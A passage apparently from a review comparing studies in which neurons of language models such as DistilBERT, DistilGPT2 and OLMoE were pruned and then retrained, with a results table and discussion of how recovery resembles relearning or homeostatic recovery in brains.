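| DistilBERT, finding names (F1) | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.928 | 99% |
| DistilGPT2, finding names (F1) | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.507 | More than all |
| OLMoE, grammar (accuracy) | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 44% |
| OLMoE, meaning (correlation with human ratings) | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 25% |

F1 combines the share of names that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score. DistilBERT regained most of its score after two passes through the training data, reaching 0.915. The table gives the result after eight passes. Retraining can therefore restore a concept that pruning removed, which matters to developers who want to delete harmful knowledge.

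The type of practice probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Lo and colleagues retrained their models on the task itself, whereas conversation gave OLMoE only indirect practice. Wang and colleagues retrained the model on part of the test material and tested it on the rest. It scored 98.9 per cent on grammar and 0.619 on meaning, both better than the intact model's scores. DistilGPT2 also exceeded its original score. Such gains must include new learning as well as recovery, so a fair comparison requires an intact model with the same extra training.

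Before DistilBERT was pruned, the neurons most sensitive to place names were concentrated in its last layer. After retraining, they were concentrated in a middle layer. Neurons that took on the concept had often responded to something similar before. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus". This resembles Makin and Krakauer's view that recovery builds on capacities a brain region already has, although Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is not precise.

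In their control experiment on DistilGPT2, removing the same number of neurons at random lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.219, far more than removing the neurons they had ranked as most important for place names. The ranking evidently did not identify the neurons that this model needed most for the task. To test whether the middle-layer neurons in DistilBERT had taken over, researchers could remove them from both the retrained model and an intact one, as experimenters do with the premotor cortex of monkeys.

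Ordinary retraining imitates relearning but not homeostatic recovery. To imitate homeostatic recovery, researchers could adjust the threshold of each neuron after the ablated component until its average activity returned to normal, without training the model on the task. If performance then recovered, the ablated component had probably supplied a drive that the others needed. If performance recovered only after retraining, the model had more likely lost information or a computation that the remaining components had to learn.
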